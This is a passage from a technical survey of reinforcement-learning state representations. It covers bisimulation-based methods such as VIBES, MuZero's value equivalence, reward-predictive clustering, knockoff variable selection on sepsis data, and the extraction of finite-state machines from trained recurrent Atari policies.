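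Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the state holds anything useful for reward. *R2R2* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which a state of $k$ numbers, trained only by self-prediction, learns the top $k$ eigenvectors of the transition matrix under the current policy. Roughly, these are the patterns that fade most slowly as the agent moves. A wall colour that stays the same for a long time is such a pattern, even if it has no effect on reward, so training must also use reward or value. *VPFlow* (2026), for instance, trains sequences of predicted states to give the right values for reaching a goal, which also prevents collapse.

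When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the robots' observations, agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted the next learned state. On the Minigrid puzzles, where the observations are clean, predicting observations worked better.

### VIBES: an adversary that receives the whole history

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, built a method called VIBES on the same two conditions. It replaces one part of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of the world and practise inside it. Dreamer trains its state to reconstruct the camera image, so a Dreamer car has as much reason to record the leaves on a tree as the traffic lights. VIBES drops the reconstruction and maximises

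$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})} + \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

The last term is reward prediction. The fraction compares two forecasts of the next learned state. The forecast in the numerator uses only the previous learned state and action. The forecast in the denominator comes from a separate network, the *adversary*, which receives the whole history. If the adversary forecasts better, the learned state has lost information that helps predict the next one.

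In the example of the courier with the closed bag, suppose the encoder records the parcel in cell 3 but not in cell 2, and half of all moves from cell 2 to cell 3 carry a parcel. The forecast made from the encoder's state can then give the correct next state a probability of only 1/2. The adversary can infer from the history whether there is a parcel, so it gives the correct next state a probability of 1. The fraction contributes $\log(1/2) \approx -0.69$. Never recording the parcel would close this gap but ruin the reward forecasts, so training pushes the encoder to record the parcel in cell 2 as well. Truly random events don't cause a gap, because neither forecaster can predict them. The encoder is therefore free to record a random event that matters, whereas the squared error discourages recording it.

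Freed and colleagues proved that, with a perfect adversary, the objective splits into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = C - \Delta - M$$

$C$ is a constant that depends only on the world and the data. $M$ measures how far the transition and reward models fall short of the best forecasts possible from the learned state. $\Delta$ is the distance from sufficiency:

$$\Delta = \sum_t \Big[ I(z_t;\, \text{history} \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) + I(r_t;\, \text{history} \mid z_t, a_t) \Big]$$

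Each $I$ is a mutual information that measures how much the history would add to a forecast made from the learned state. $\Delta$ is zero exactly when the history adds nothing. If some encoder and model can forecast perfectly, and the data cover all histories and actions, then every best solution groups histories by a bisimulation.

The encoder that Freed and colleagues use can't reach $\Delta = 0$. It outputs 50 numbers, scaled to a vector of length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The trick with codes 0.001 apart no longer works, because the noise hides the difference between them. Any code could also, with some tiny probability, come from any history, which rules out perfect sufficiency in every task where the history matters. The shortfall can be small if the codes are far apart compared with the noise. But $\Delta$ can't be measured directly, and there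 is no formula yet for how much reward is lost at a given $\Delta$. An encoder that kept the entire history would also have $\Delta = 0$, so the pressure to drop distractors comes from the noise, which limits how much the code can hold.

The first test was the Distracting Control Suite, in which agents control simulated bodies from camera images while videos play in the background, the body changes colour and the camera moves. Freed and colleagues trained agents on six tasks at the suite's easiest level, for 500,000 steps each, and tested them with background videos the agents had not seen in training.

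| Method | Mean return, six tasks | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM (masked images plus a bisimulation loss) | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe (matches predicted states to encoded ones) | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES networks trained to reconstruct images | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |

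Most of the improvement over reconstruction comes from predicting reward and the next state. With nearly the same networks, replacing reconstruction with these predictions raises the mean from 417 to 606, and adding the adversary raises it by another 95. Freed and colleagues suspect that the adversary matters most when the images hide part of the situation. If the environment is deterministic and the images show everything, the adversary's term reduces to a constant. On Walker-walk, reconstruction did slightly better than VIBES, and they leave the reason open.

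In Reacher-easy, an arm has to touch a target that appears in a random place. Freed and colleagues think other methods do badly here because they favour things the agent can move, and the arm can't move the target. A state that has to predict reward must include the target. The encoder also placed two situations close together when they differed only by rotating the arm and target through the same angle. Such situations require the same actions, so the learned state is in one respect more compact than the simulator's own variables, which include the absolute angles.

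In Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of photographed rooms. VIBES scored lower than DreamerV3 on both tasks, with 562 against 607 on the cube and 757 against 851 on the tap. Neither difference was statistically significant with six runs each, though this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. DreamerV3 also had about three times as many parameters (10.5 million against 3.3 million) and about twice as much experience of the environment. The learned states differed far more than the scores. On the cube task, 41% of a state's nearest neighbours showed the same room for DreamerV3, compared with 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1%.

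The third test had no images, so methods that depend on cropping or recolouring them couldn't be used. A simulated snake with 100 links had to bring its nose to a target, using 401 numbers about its joints, its movement and the target's direction. In four runs per method, VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than DreamerV3 or the reconstruction version. Because VIBES keeps only what helps predict reward, its state suits one reward function. If the reward changes, what VIBES discarded may become essential, and the encoder has to learn again.

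### MuZero: reward, value and policy

MuZero drops the comparison between predicted and encoded states altogether. Its encoder turns past observations into a starting state, and a transition network then runs forward through the next $K$ recorded actions without any new observations. At each of these steps, training compares three predictions with targets:

- the reward, with the reward the agent actually received
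- the policy, with how often MuZero's search tried each action
- the value, with the rewards over the next $n$ steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero and describes its starting state as having "no special semantics beyond its support for future predictions". A constant state would predict rewards and values incorrectly, so MuZero needs no stop-gradient to prevent the state from becoming constant. MuZero aims for value equivalence, and the loss does not require the state to encode features that don't affect rewards, values, or the search's choices.

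*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned models predict reward. It trained 30 agents each on CartPole and a moon-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' forecasts with the true rewards. The forecasts for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with every further step, even within the five or ten steps that training covers. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In CartPole and the landing game, models from early in training were bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. This is a problem because planning is meant to find better policies.

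MuZero still works because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and scored plans only by simulating them in the learned model, planning failed completely in the landing game and Breakout. MuZero's state is therefore likely to be roughly sufficient for the actions the agent usually takes. Value equivalence for all policies would require data about actions the agent has mostly stopped taking. Ni and colleagues list EfficientZero, a later variant of MuZero, among the methods that do train the state to predict the next state.

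### Distances that imitate bisimulation

In a strict bisimulation, two situations with rewards of 1.00 and 1.01 are simply different. A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes or no with a distance. For a fixed policy,

$$d(s_i, s_j) = c_R\,|r_i - r_j| + c_T\, W_d(P_i, P_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the expected reward in $s_i$, and $P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next situation. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn $P_i$ into $P_j$. The encoder learns to place the codes for $s_i$ and $s_j$ a distance $d(s_i,s_j)$ apart.

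For a courier that always goes right, with $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, cell 3 with a parcel is at distance 1 from cell 3 without one, because the rewards differ by 1 and both lead to the same next state. Cell 2 with a parcel is at distance 0.9 from cell 2 without one. Cells 2 and 3 without a parcel are at distance 0, so they share a code. The metric is meant to capture bisimulation under one policy, which is a weaker standard than bisimulation under all actions.

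It also averages rewards over that policy's actions. If only the first of two actions earns a reward of 1 in one state, and only the second does in another, a policy that picks at random averages 0.5 in both states, so the reward term doesn't distinguish them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual reward gap as imprecise and compare state-action pairs instead. They also let the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ adapt during training.

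Rare rewards cause a worse problem. No two situations can be further apart than

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{i,j}|r_i - r_j|$$

If the agent hasn't found a reward yet, every difference in reward is zero, so every distance is zero and the loss trains the encoder to give everything the same code. That code is enough for a courier that always goes left, but useless to one that still has to discover that deliveries earn reward.

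*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the true rewards with random draws from a learned reward predictor, which outputs a mean and a spread no smaller than a set minimum. Two independent draws with variance $\Sigma$ differ by $2\sqrt{\Sigma/\pi}$ on average even if both means are zero, so the expected distance stays above zero. This rules out total collapse, but noise of equal size everywhere doesn't show which situations differ. That information has to come from the predicted means and the transition model. The means help distinguish situations even when rewards are rare, because Liang and colleagues train the predictor on the discounted sum of the next several rewards, which spreads a rare reward back over the steps before it.

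In tests on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method succeeded 87.9% of the time at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back, well above the methods it was compared with. Each figure comes from three runs, and the method also gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a comparison without the bonus, using predicted rewards still worked better than using true ones on most of the three tasks tested. The agent must still find a reward, though the repair keeps the codes distinct until it does.

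### Clustering: start with one group and split

The last route starts from total collapse and works its way out. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, take a fixed set of recordings and proceed much as one would by hand in the courier world:

1. Put all observations in one cluster.
2. Train a network to predict the immediate reward of each action, and split observations whose predictions differ by more than a threshold.
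3. Train a network to predict which cluster comes next after each action. From this, compute each observation's *successor features*, the expected number of future visits to each cluster, with later visits counting for less. Split observations whose successor features differ by more than a second threshold.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing splits.
5. Train a final network to assign new observations to the clusters.

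Nobody has to choose the number of clusters. Lehnert and colleagues proved that the procedure reaches its target, the reward-predictive standard, with as few clusters as possible, up to approximation error, if every prediction is within half a threshold of the truth and the discount factor is below 1/2. Much higher discount factors also worked in their experiments. When outcomes are random, the procedure may separate states that the standard would allow it to merge. For example, state A from earlier, which leads to a sure 0.5, has different successor features from state B, which leads to 0 or 1, so step 3 would separate them, as a bisimulation does.

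The main test was a combination lock shown as three handwritten digits. The lock gives a reward when the first two dials both show 9, and the third dial is broken and spins at random. From images alone, the procedure found exactly 100 clusters, one for each setting of the two working dials, after excluding less than 0.5% of the data as stray clusters caused by prediction errors.

Lehnert and colleagues then froze the encoder and changed the lock. In one version a dial turned the other way, in another an action swapped two digits, and both had new winning combinations. An agent with the frozen encoder learned faster than one that started from scratch. An agent that started from a network trained to play the old lock did worse than starting from scratch, because it first had to unlearn its old behavior. The frozen encoder helped even when the left dial was broken instead of the right, although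 it discarded the right dial's digit, which now mattered. The agent could still turn the middle dial to 9 and then keep turning the right one until it received the reward.

The procedure makes no assumption about how the actions in the recordings were chosen, but it needs a reward and a next cluster for every action in every observation. Where the recordings lack an action, the networks must generalise from similar observations, and a wrong prediction can split a group that belongs together or merge two that should be separate. The procedure also needs all the data at once, so an agent that was still exploring would have to rerun it from scratch as new data arrived. Finally, the labels of its hundred clusters are unrelated. The code for "3 and 7" is no closer to the code for "3 and 8" than to any other, so the codes don't reflect that the lock has two dials.

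## What keeps the learned state small without losing what matters?

A copy of the whole history is always sufficient, so requiring sufficiency alone does not keep the learned state small. Something else in the method has to make the state drop detail.

One way to keep the state small is to allow the encoder only a few numbers. This is a weaker limit than it seems, because a single number, such as the courier's value, can identify all five combinations of cell and parcel. VIBES adds random noise to its code, which sets a firmer limit on how much information the code can carry.

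Another is to charge the encoder for information. An *information bottleneck*, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues published in 1999, trains the encoder to maximise

$$I(Z;\ \text{future rewards}) - \beta\, I(Z;\ \text{history})$$

where $Z$ is the learned state and the actions are given. The first term counts the bits that the state supplies about reward, the second counts the bits it stores about the history, and $\beta$ sets the price of storage. At $\beta = 0.2$, a detail that takes up one bit is worth keeping if it adds more than 0.2 bits about reward. The courier's wall colour takes up one bit and adds nothing, so any positive price removes it. At a price of 1 or more, a constant state does at least as well as any other, because a state can't hold more bits about reward than it holds about the history it came from.

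The designer has to choose a penalty per bit that is neither too low nor too high, but the number of bits doesn't reflect how much reward is at stake. A crash that loses 1,000 points and a bump that loses 1 contribute the same number of bits if they are equally common and equally predictable. A high penalty can therefore remove the warning signs of both from the learned state.

### Choosing among named variables

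In medicine, the observation is often a table of named measurements, and compressing it can mean choosing which columns to keep. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, call a subset of the variables sufficient if the expected reward depends only on the subset and the action, and if the other variables don't help predict the subset's next values. The minimal sufficient state is the smallest such subset.

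The smallest sufficient subset of variables is unique if every combination of next values has some chance of following every situation and action. Duplicate variables break this condition. If a table lists a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either column will do, so there are two equally small subsets. The coarsest sufficient grouping is still unique, because either column gives the same groups.

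Ma and colleagues work backwards from the reward because 47 variables have about 140 trillion subsets, too many to test. They first select the variables that predict the immediate reward. In each later round, they select the variables that predict the next values of those already found, stopping when a round adds nothing new.

A simulation with 20 variables shows why the rounds are necessary. The first variable affected the reward, and the second affected the next value of the first. Nine more depended only on their own previous values, and the last nine were fresh random noise at every step. Selecting variables that predict the immediate reward found only the first. Selecting variables that predict the reward or *any* variable's next value found the first two, but also the nine that predict themselves. Working backwards from the reward found exactly the first two.

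Knockoffs help each round's test distinguish relevant variables from those that only look relevant by chance. A *knockoff* is a fake copy of a variable. Knockoffs relate to one another and to the real variables just as the originals do, so swapping any originals with their knockoffs would leave the joint probabilities unchanged. But a knockoff adds no information about the outcome once the real variables are known. A learning method such as a random forest takes the originals and knockoffs together and rates the importance of each.

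Let $W_j$ be the importance of variable $j$ minus the importance of its knockoff. An irrelevant variable beats its knockoff only by luck, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be $-5$ as $5$. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The test selects every variable with $W_j \geq t$, using the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

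Suppose $q = 0.1$, 30 variables score at least $t$, and 2 score $-t$ or less. The ratio is $(1 + 2)/30 = 0.1$, so this threshold passes, and on average at most about a tenth of the selected variables will be irrelevant. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a single test at $q = 0.1$ must select at least ten variables or none. A looser version leaves out the 1 and can return shorter lists, but it controls only a modified error rate, which adds $1/q$ to the number of selected variables in the denominator. At $q = 0.1$, one irrelevant variable among three selected then counts as $1/(3 + 10) = 1/13$ instead of $1/3$.

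Knockoff tests also assume independent records, but consecutive readings from one patient are dependent. Ma and colleagues split the time steps into $K$ groups by assigning every $K$-th step to the same group, so that two steps from the same patient in the same group are at least $K$ steps apart. They run the procedure on each group and keep the variables selected in at least half of the groups. This works if the dependence between steps fades quickly enough.

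In one test, CartPole's four variables were mixed with up to 996 irrelevant ones, and the method kept only the original four. When the irrelevant variables were correlated over time, policies trained on all the variables earned a reward of only 10 to 15, while policies trained on the selected ones earned roughly 100 more.

The health data covered 47 variables for patients with sepsis and came from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each of the 25 actions combined a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was the inverse of the SOFA score, which grades organ failure.

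| How the variables were chosen | Number kept | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards from reward, with knockoffs | 3 | 0.31 |
| Predict the immediate reward | 2 | −0.01 |
| Sparse linear method | 3 | −1.26 |
| Predict reward or any next value | 45 | −1.96 |
| No selection | 47 | −2.34 |

Two of the three variables in the top row were urine output over the last four hours and total urine output. Earlier work had found that both matter to the dosing decisions of doctors and of a learned policy. The match is less impressive because urine output can count toward the SOFA score's kidney grade, which makes it part of the reward. No patient received treatment from any of these policies, so the returns are estimates from old records. The sparse linear method also selected three variables, all different from those in the top row.

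### Action-sufficient states

*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu et al., 2022) applies the same backwards rule to a state that a network learns from camera images, which have no named columns. The network also learns a graph whose arrows show which state dimensions affect the reward and which affect each other's next values. A dimension belongs to the *action-sufficient state* if it has an arrow to the next reward or to the next value of a dimension that already belongs. Despite its name, this state includes every dimension with a path to future reward, so it is much closer to reward-sufficiency than to the loose requirement of knowing the best action.

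The training objective favors kept dimensions that are informative about the return and dropped dimensions that are not. It subtracts separately weighted penalties for the information taken from the observations and for the number of dimensions kept. The network must also reconstruct the images, but the policy receives only the kept dimensions.

On CarRacing, a driving game, the network learned 32 dimensions from 10,000 drives with random actions, and 21 of those dimensions had a path to the reward. With natural videos playing in the background, agents that used these 21 scored 938 and 954, depending on how they learned their policy. An agent trained with a bisimulation metric scored 803, and Dreamer scored 621.

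The count of 21 depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the courier's state stored "parcel plus wall colour" in one number and "parcel minus wall colour" in another. Both numbers would help to predict the reward, so the rule would keep both, although one number for the parcel would be enough. Huang and colleagues proved that the data determine the model only in the linear case, and even there only up to a rotation or reflection of the axes, which still allows this kind of mixing. They penalise the number of arrows to favour simple graphs, but they have no proof that this finds the right axes for images.

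### Objectives that discard too much

Many methods train the encoder before there is any reward to predict, by maximising some other quantity. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues examined three common choices:

- *Forward information*, $I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t)$, measures how well the state and action predict the next state.
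- *State-only information*, $I(Z_{t+k};\, Z_t)$, measures how well the state predicts a later one when the action is unknown.
- *Inverse information*, $I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, measures how well two states reveal the action that the agent took at the first of them.

They call an objective sufficient if every state that maximises it preserves the action values under the best policy.

Inverse information fails this test, although it is meant to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest. In the courier world, with states one step apart, the cell alone is enough to identify every action. For example, a courier that was in cell 2 and is now in cell 3 went right. An encoder can therefore drop the parcel and still maximize inverse information.

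Training the state to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't fix this. The encoder would then have to record the parcel in cell 3, where it earns a reward, but could still ignore it in cell 2, where the courier has to decide which way to go. Rakelly's (2022) plain-language account of the work, *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, gives the example of a car at a traffic light. The car's movement shows whether the action was to stop or go, whatever the colour of the light, so an encoder can merge red with green.

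State-only information instead fails because it ignores which action leads where. Two junctions might lead to the same two places, but with left and right swapped. If the recorded driver turned at random, the forecast of where the car will go next is the same at both junctions, so an encoder can merge them. But a driver who wants to reach one of the places must turn left at one junction and right at the other. In Rakelly and colleagues' small examples of both failures, planning with the merged states earned half of the best possible return.

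Forward information passes this test for every reward function if several conditions hold. The original observation must contain the true state, the data must cover all states, training must reach the maximum, and the reward must depend only on the state. If the courier earned a point for going right whenever the randomly changing wall was red, the wall's colour would affect its best action without helping to predict the next state, so the encoder could drop the colour.

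Rakelly and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the resulting states. The agent can't move the fruit, and the encoder trained on inverse information recorded the fruit's position poorly. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and earned lower final returns.

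In a second version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper's position directly, so under random play its current position does not predict its future position. A decoder trained on the state-only encoder's output predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance. An agent using that encoder could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Forward information worked in both versions, and its advantage grew when randomly coloured circles filled the background.

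The two failed objectives allow an encoder to drop important information, but they don't force it to. An information bottleneck makes this more likely, because it favours the smallest state that maximises the objective and so tends to remove any information the objective doesn't require. In the plain-language account, Rakelly applies a bottleneck for that purpose.

### Objectives that keep too much

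Preserving forward information keeps everything predictable in the state, including clouds that drift slowly across the windscreen. Bisimulation is supposed to discard the clouds because they don't affect reward. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested a widely used implementation of the bisimulation metric in a two-dimensional maze, with five irrelevant noise variables added to the observation. The learned state hardly responded to noise drawn independently at each step, but it responded far more when the noise was correlated over time.

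The fault lies in the training, because the true bisimulation distance between two situations that differ only in noise is zero whether or not the noise persists. The loss compares the *predicted next states* of two situations, and a transition model can predict noise that persists. Suppose each noise variable keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value from one step to the next. If two codes differ by an amount $c$ because of noise, their predicted successors differ by about $\rho c$, so the loss pulls the codes towards a difference of $\gamma\rho c$. Fresh noise has $\rho = 0$, so the difference vanishes after one such update. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, more than half of it remains after ten updates. This calculation leaves out everything else in training, but it fits the finding of Bastankhah and colleagues that the transition model's predictions tracked the noise in much the same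 way as the learned state did.

Inverse models had a different weakness in the same kind of maze. Their encoder learned the noise if it had influenced the actions in the training data, because the noise then helped to predict those actions. It left the noise out only when the policy that collected the data had acted mostly independently of it.

Bastankhah and colleagues favour *empowerment*, which trains an agent to acquire many skills whose outcomes are easy to tell apart. The encoder keeps whatever helps identify the skill from where the agent started and ended up. Noise that the agent can't influence doesn't help, however long it lasts. In tests on a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera, the learned state varied roughly a thousand times more with the relevant variables than with the correlated noise.

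The guarantee covers only rewards that depend on what the agent controls and on what affects that control. In the catching game, the agent does not control the falling fruit, and the fruit does not affect how the paddle moves, so the fruit counts as noise under this definition.

### Leaving reward out

All these reward-free methods let an agent learn its state before it finds any reward, and then use that state for several tasks. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) aim for a state that is *Markov*, meaning that earlier states add no information about the true situation beyond what the current one provides. They combine an inverse model with a contrastive task, in which a classifier must distinguish real pairs of consecutive states from shuffled ones.

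The second task fixes the courier's problem. A pair that shows cell 2 without a parcel and then cell 3 with one can't be real, so recording the parcel helps the classifier. Combining the two tasks also prevents collapse, because a constant state would be useless for both.

On a 6 × 6 grid that the agent saw only as noisy images, the learned state recovered the layout without using reward in training. An agent that used this state learned as well as one that received its true position. The inverse model alone did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the contrastive task is needed. On simulated robots, where training also used reward, adding both training tasks to a strong existing method sped up learning in four cases and slowed it in one.

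A Markov state can omit something that the reward depends on. Suppose a traffic light changes on its own schedule and never affects how the car moves. A state without the light is Markov, because earlier states without the light contain no information about its colour, but a policy that uses this state can't make the car respond to the light. In practice, the contrastive task would probably keep the light in the state, since its colour usually stays the same from one image to the next and so helps to identify shuffled pairs, but it would keep the drifting clouds for the same reason.

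Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, add a small second encoder that shrinks the output of a large pretrained image encoder from 75,264 numbers to a code of 6,272. They train the second encoder using a bisimulation distance with the reward term removed. By definition, this distance is zero between any two situations, as the full distance also is for an agent that has yet to find a reward. A separate penalty keeps the codes apart by requiring them to vary. It exempts the direction in which they vary most, because for these image encoders that direction mostly reflects the background. The method therefore assumes that the background is the largest source of variation, which Toso and colleagues say may not hold for every encoder or environment.

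Where it does hold, the new model copes better with changed backgrounds than the model it builds on. In a maze with the original background, the new model reached its goal 78% of the time, against 80% for the older one. Across five variations that changed the background or added moving dots, the older model lost 21.5% of its success rate on average, while the new one lost nothing. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, with little training data, the new model did worse on the familiar background (36% against 48%) but better on average across the changed ones (about 33% against 25%). Each rate comes from 50 attempts, so gaps of a few points mean little.

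The planner in these tests doesn't need a reward because it receives a picture of the goal and tries to reach a state whose code is similar to the goal's. If the goal differs from the current state only in something the encoder has dropped, both have the same code, and the planner has no difference to reduce.

Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no objective can produce a state that is smaller than the one forward information produces and still sufficient for every task. This is plausible because someone could invent a reward that depends on almost any predictable detail. For example, if the courier's wall kept its colour for several steps, a customer might pay only for parcels that arrive while the wall is red. An encoder trained before the customer appears would have no information about whether the colour will matter.

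## Can a state be extracted from an agent that is already trained?

The methods described so far train an encoder to keep what its designers choose. Extracting a state from a trained agent should instead show which distinctions that agent makes, including unnecessary ones. For example, if a courier has learned to turn left at red walls, a state extracted from it should include the wall's colour, even though an encoder trained on recordings of the courier could drop the colour.

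### Rounding a network's memory

A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that many such memories track only a few discrete facts. To expose them, they round the numbers:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and the features it computes from each image.
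2. Train two *quantised bottleneck networks*, one on the memories and one on the features. Each compresses its input into a short code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the input from the code.
3. Insert both into the agent, so that its memory and features pass through the codes at every step.
4. If the score drops, train the altered network to give the same action probabilities as the original.

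Rounding is a problem for gradient descent, because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded output the same. Koul and colleagues compute the gradients as if the rounding weren't there. Before rounding, each entry passes through

$$1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat around zero, so the network can easily settle on the code 0.

The altered agent then plays again while a program records each memory code, the observation code that follows, the next memory code and the action. The result is a *Moore machine*, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action and a table gives the next state after each observation. A memory code with 64 entries could take about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ values, but the Pong agent visited only about 380 of them.

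A standard algorithm then merges states that have the same action and lead to the same merged states after every observation. This is the bisimulation check with the agent's action in place of the reward. The small machine therefore preserves what the agent does, but may lose information needed to predict reward. For a courier that can see its parcel, the best policy needs two states, while predicting reward takes five.

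On small artificial tasks where the smallest possible machine was known, the method found it in 11 of 12 runs. The ranges below cover four choices of code length on six Atari games.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observation codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
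| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are small partly because they lost information. In Breakout, the player has to press fire to continue after clearing the first board, but the altered network never does. This moment is so rare in the recordings that the bottleneck could miss it and still reconstruct most memories well.

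The smallest Pong machine has one state per action, and the current observation alone determines the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong agent makes no meaningful use of its memory. They found the opposite in Bowling and Freeway, where the machines have only one observation code and therefore ignore the screen.

### What minimisation hid

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the merged states of these machines were very hard to interpret. A single state of the small Pong machine covered frames that a person would call completely different. The merging algorithm does not prevent this, because it only checks actions.

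They went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawing, for instance by replacing a long unbranched chain of states with one arrow. This leaves the *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation. Pong had just one, which the agent reached once per round to choose among three loops. The images that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each.

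Danesh and colleagues test whether such choices matter by deleting the least-used branch at a decision point and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They keep the deletion if the score does not drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, this procedure removed every decision point without lowering the score. The remaining machine plays a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen. The result was the same for agents trained with a second, stronger learning algorithm.

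The earlier work found that the Pong agent needs no memory, and the later work found that it needs no observations. Both can be true. A courier that starts in cell 1 and sees its parcel can follow the best policy by looking at each picture and remembering nothing. It can also ignore the pictures, repeat "right, right, right, left, left", and get the same reward. The two methods give different results only if something unexpected happens, such as a move that fails, and these versions of the Atari games contained no chance events. The deletions therefore show what an agent needs to get the same score, not how the original network played. In most of the games, what the original network did next depended on the screen.

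In tasks with some randomness, observations mattered. The CartPole machine shrank from seven states to four with a perfect score, and its two decision points are easy to understand. It keeps pushing one way until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a push the other way. In Lunar Lander, a moon-landing game, 184 of 195 decision points remained after the deletions. On Atari games with added randomness, the approach mostly failed because different runs passed through largely different states. Danesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rounding caused this or whether the networks had memorised many separate routines.

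### Newer ways to extract a machine

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) reused the bottlenecks to obtain controllers that a program can check against formal requirements. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) list three weaknesses of the bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length, the memory updates can't be random, and the gradients are biased because training ignores the rounding step. Their replacement picks one of a fixed number of memory states directly and learns to imitate the agent's recorded actions.

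Three memory states were usually enough for a single known environment. In a network-control problem with 117,000 true states, the original policy scored −12.56 in simulation and the three-state controller scored −12.71 (higher is better). The controller's score is exact because a program can compute it from the environment's rules. When one policy had to handle thousands of variants of an environment, the controller could score much further below the original policy. In one such case, a version of the imitating network with continuous memory matched the original policy, so restricting memory to discrete states caused the lower score.

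In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extract machines from small networks trained by imitation, without reward, to do arithmetic by moving around a grid and writing symbols. They group memory vectors that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other into states, then merge states until each symbol leads from any given state to only one next state. If the merging runs into a contradiction, they halve $\varepsilon$ and start again. Proofs written by GPT-6 Astra show that the machines are correct for inputs of any length, although the networks were trained on numbers of at most five digits.

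Extending the proof to the network itself requires assuming that the network's memory never leaves the extracted graph. In one test, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. The proofs also cover machines with different numbers of states that carry out the same algorithm, so correct behaviour alone doesn't determine the internal state.

### P-learning: from values back to the world

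Many agents have no recurrent memory to round but do estimate action values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* introduces *P-learning*, which uses these values to recover a model of the world. P-learning holds the values, the policy and the rewards fixed and searches for the transition probabilities $P$ that fit them, whereas Q-learning searches for values that fit the world.

In the courier example, this can be done by hand. Going left from cell 2 with a parcel gives no immediate reward and has an action value of 1.78, so the next situation must have a value of 1.78/0.9 ≈ 1.98. Only cell 1 with a parcel has that value. The five values all differ, so the same calculation identifies the next situation for every move. It can't recover the wall's next colour, because the colour doesn't affect any value.

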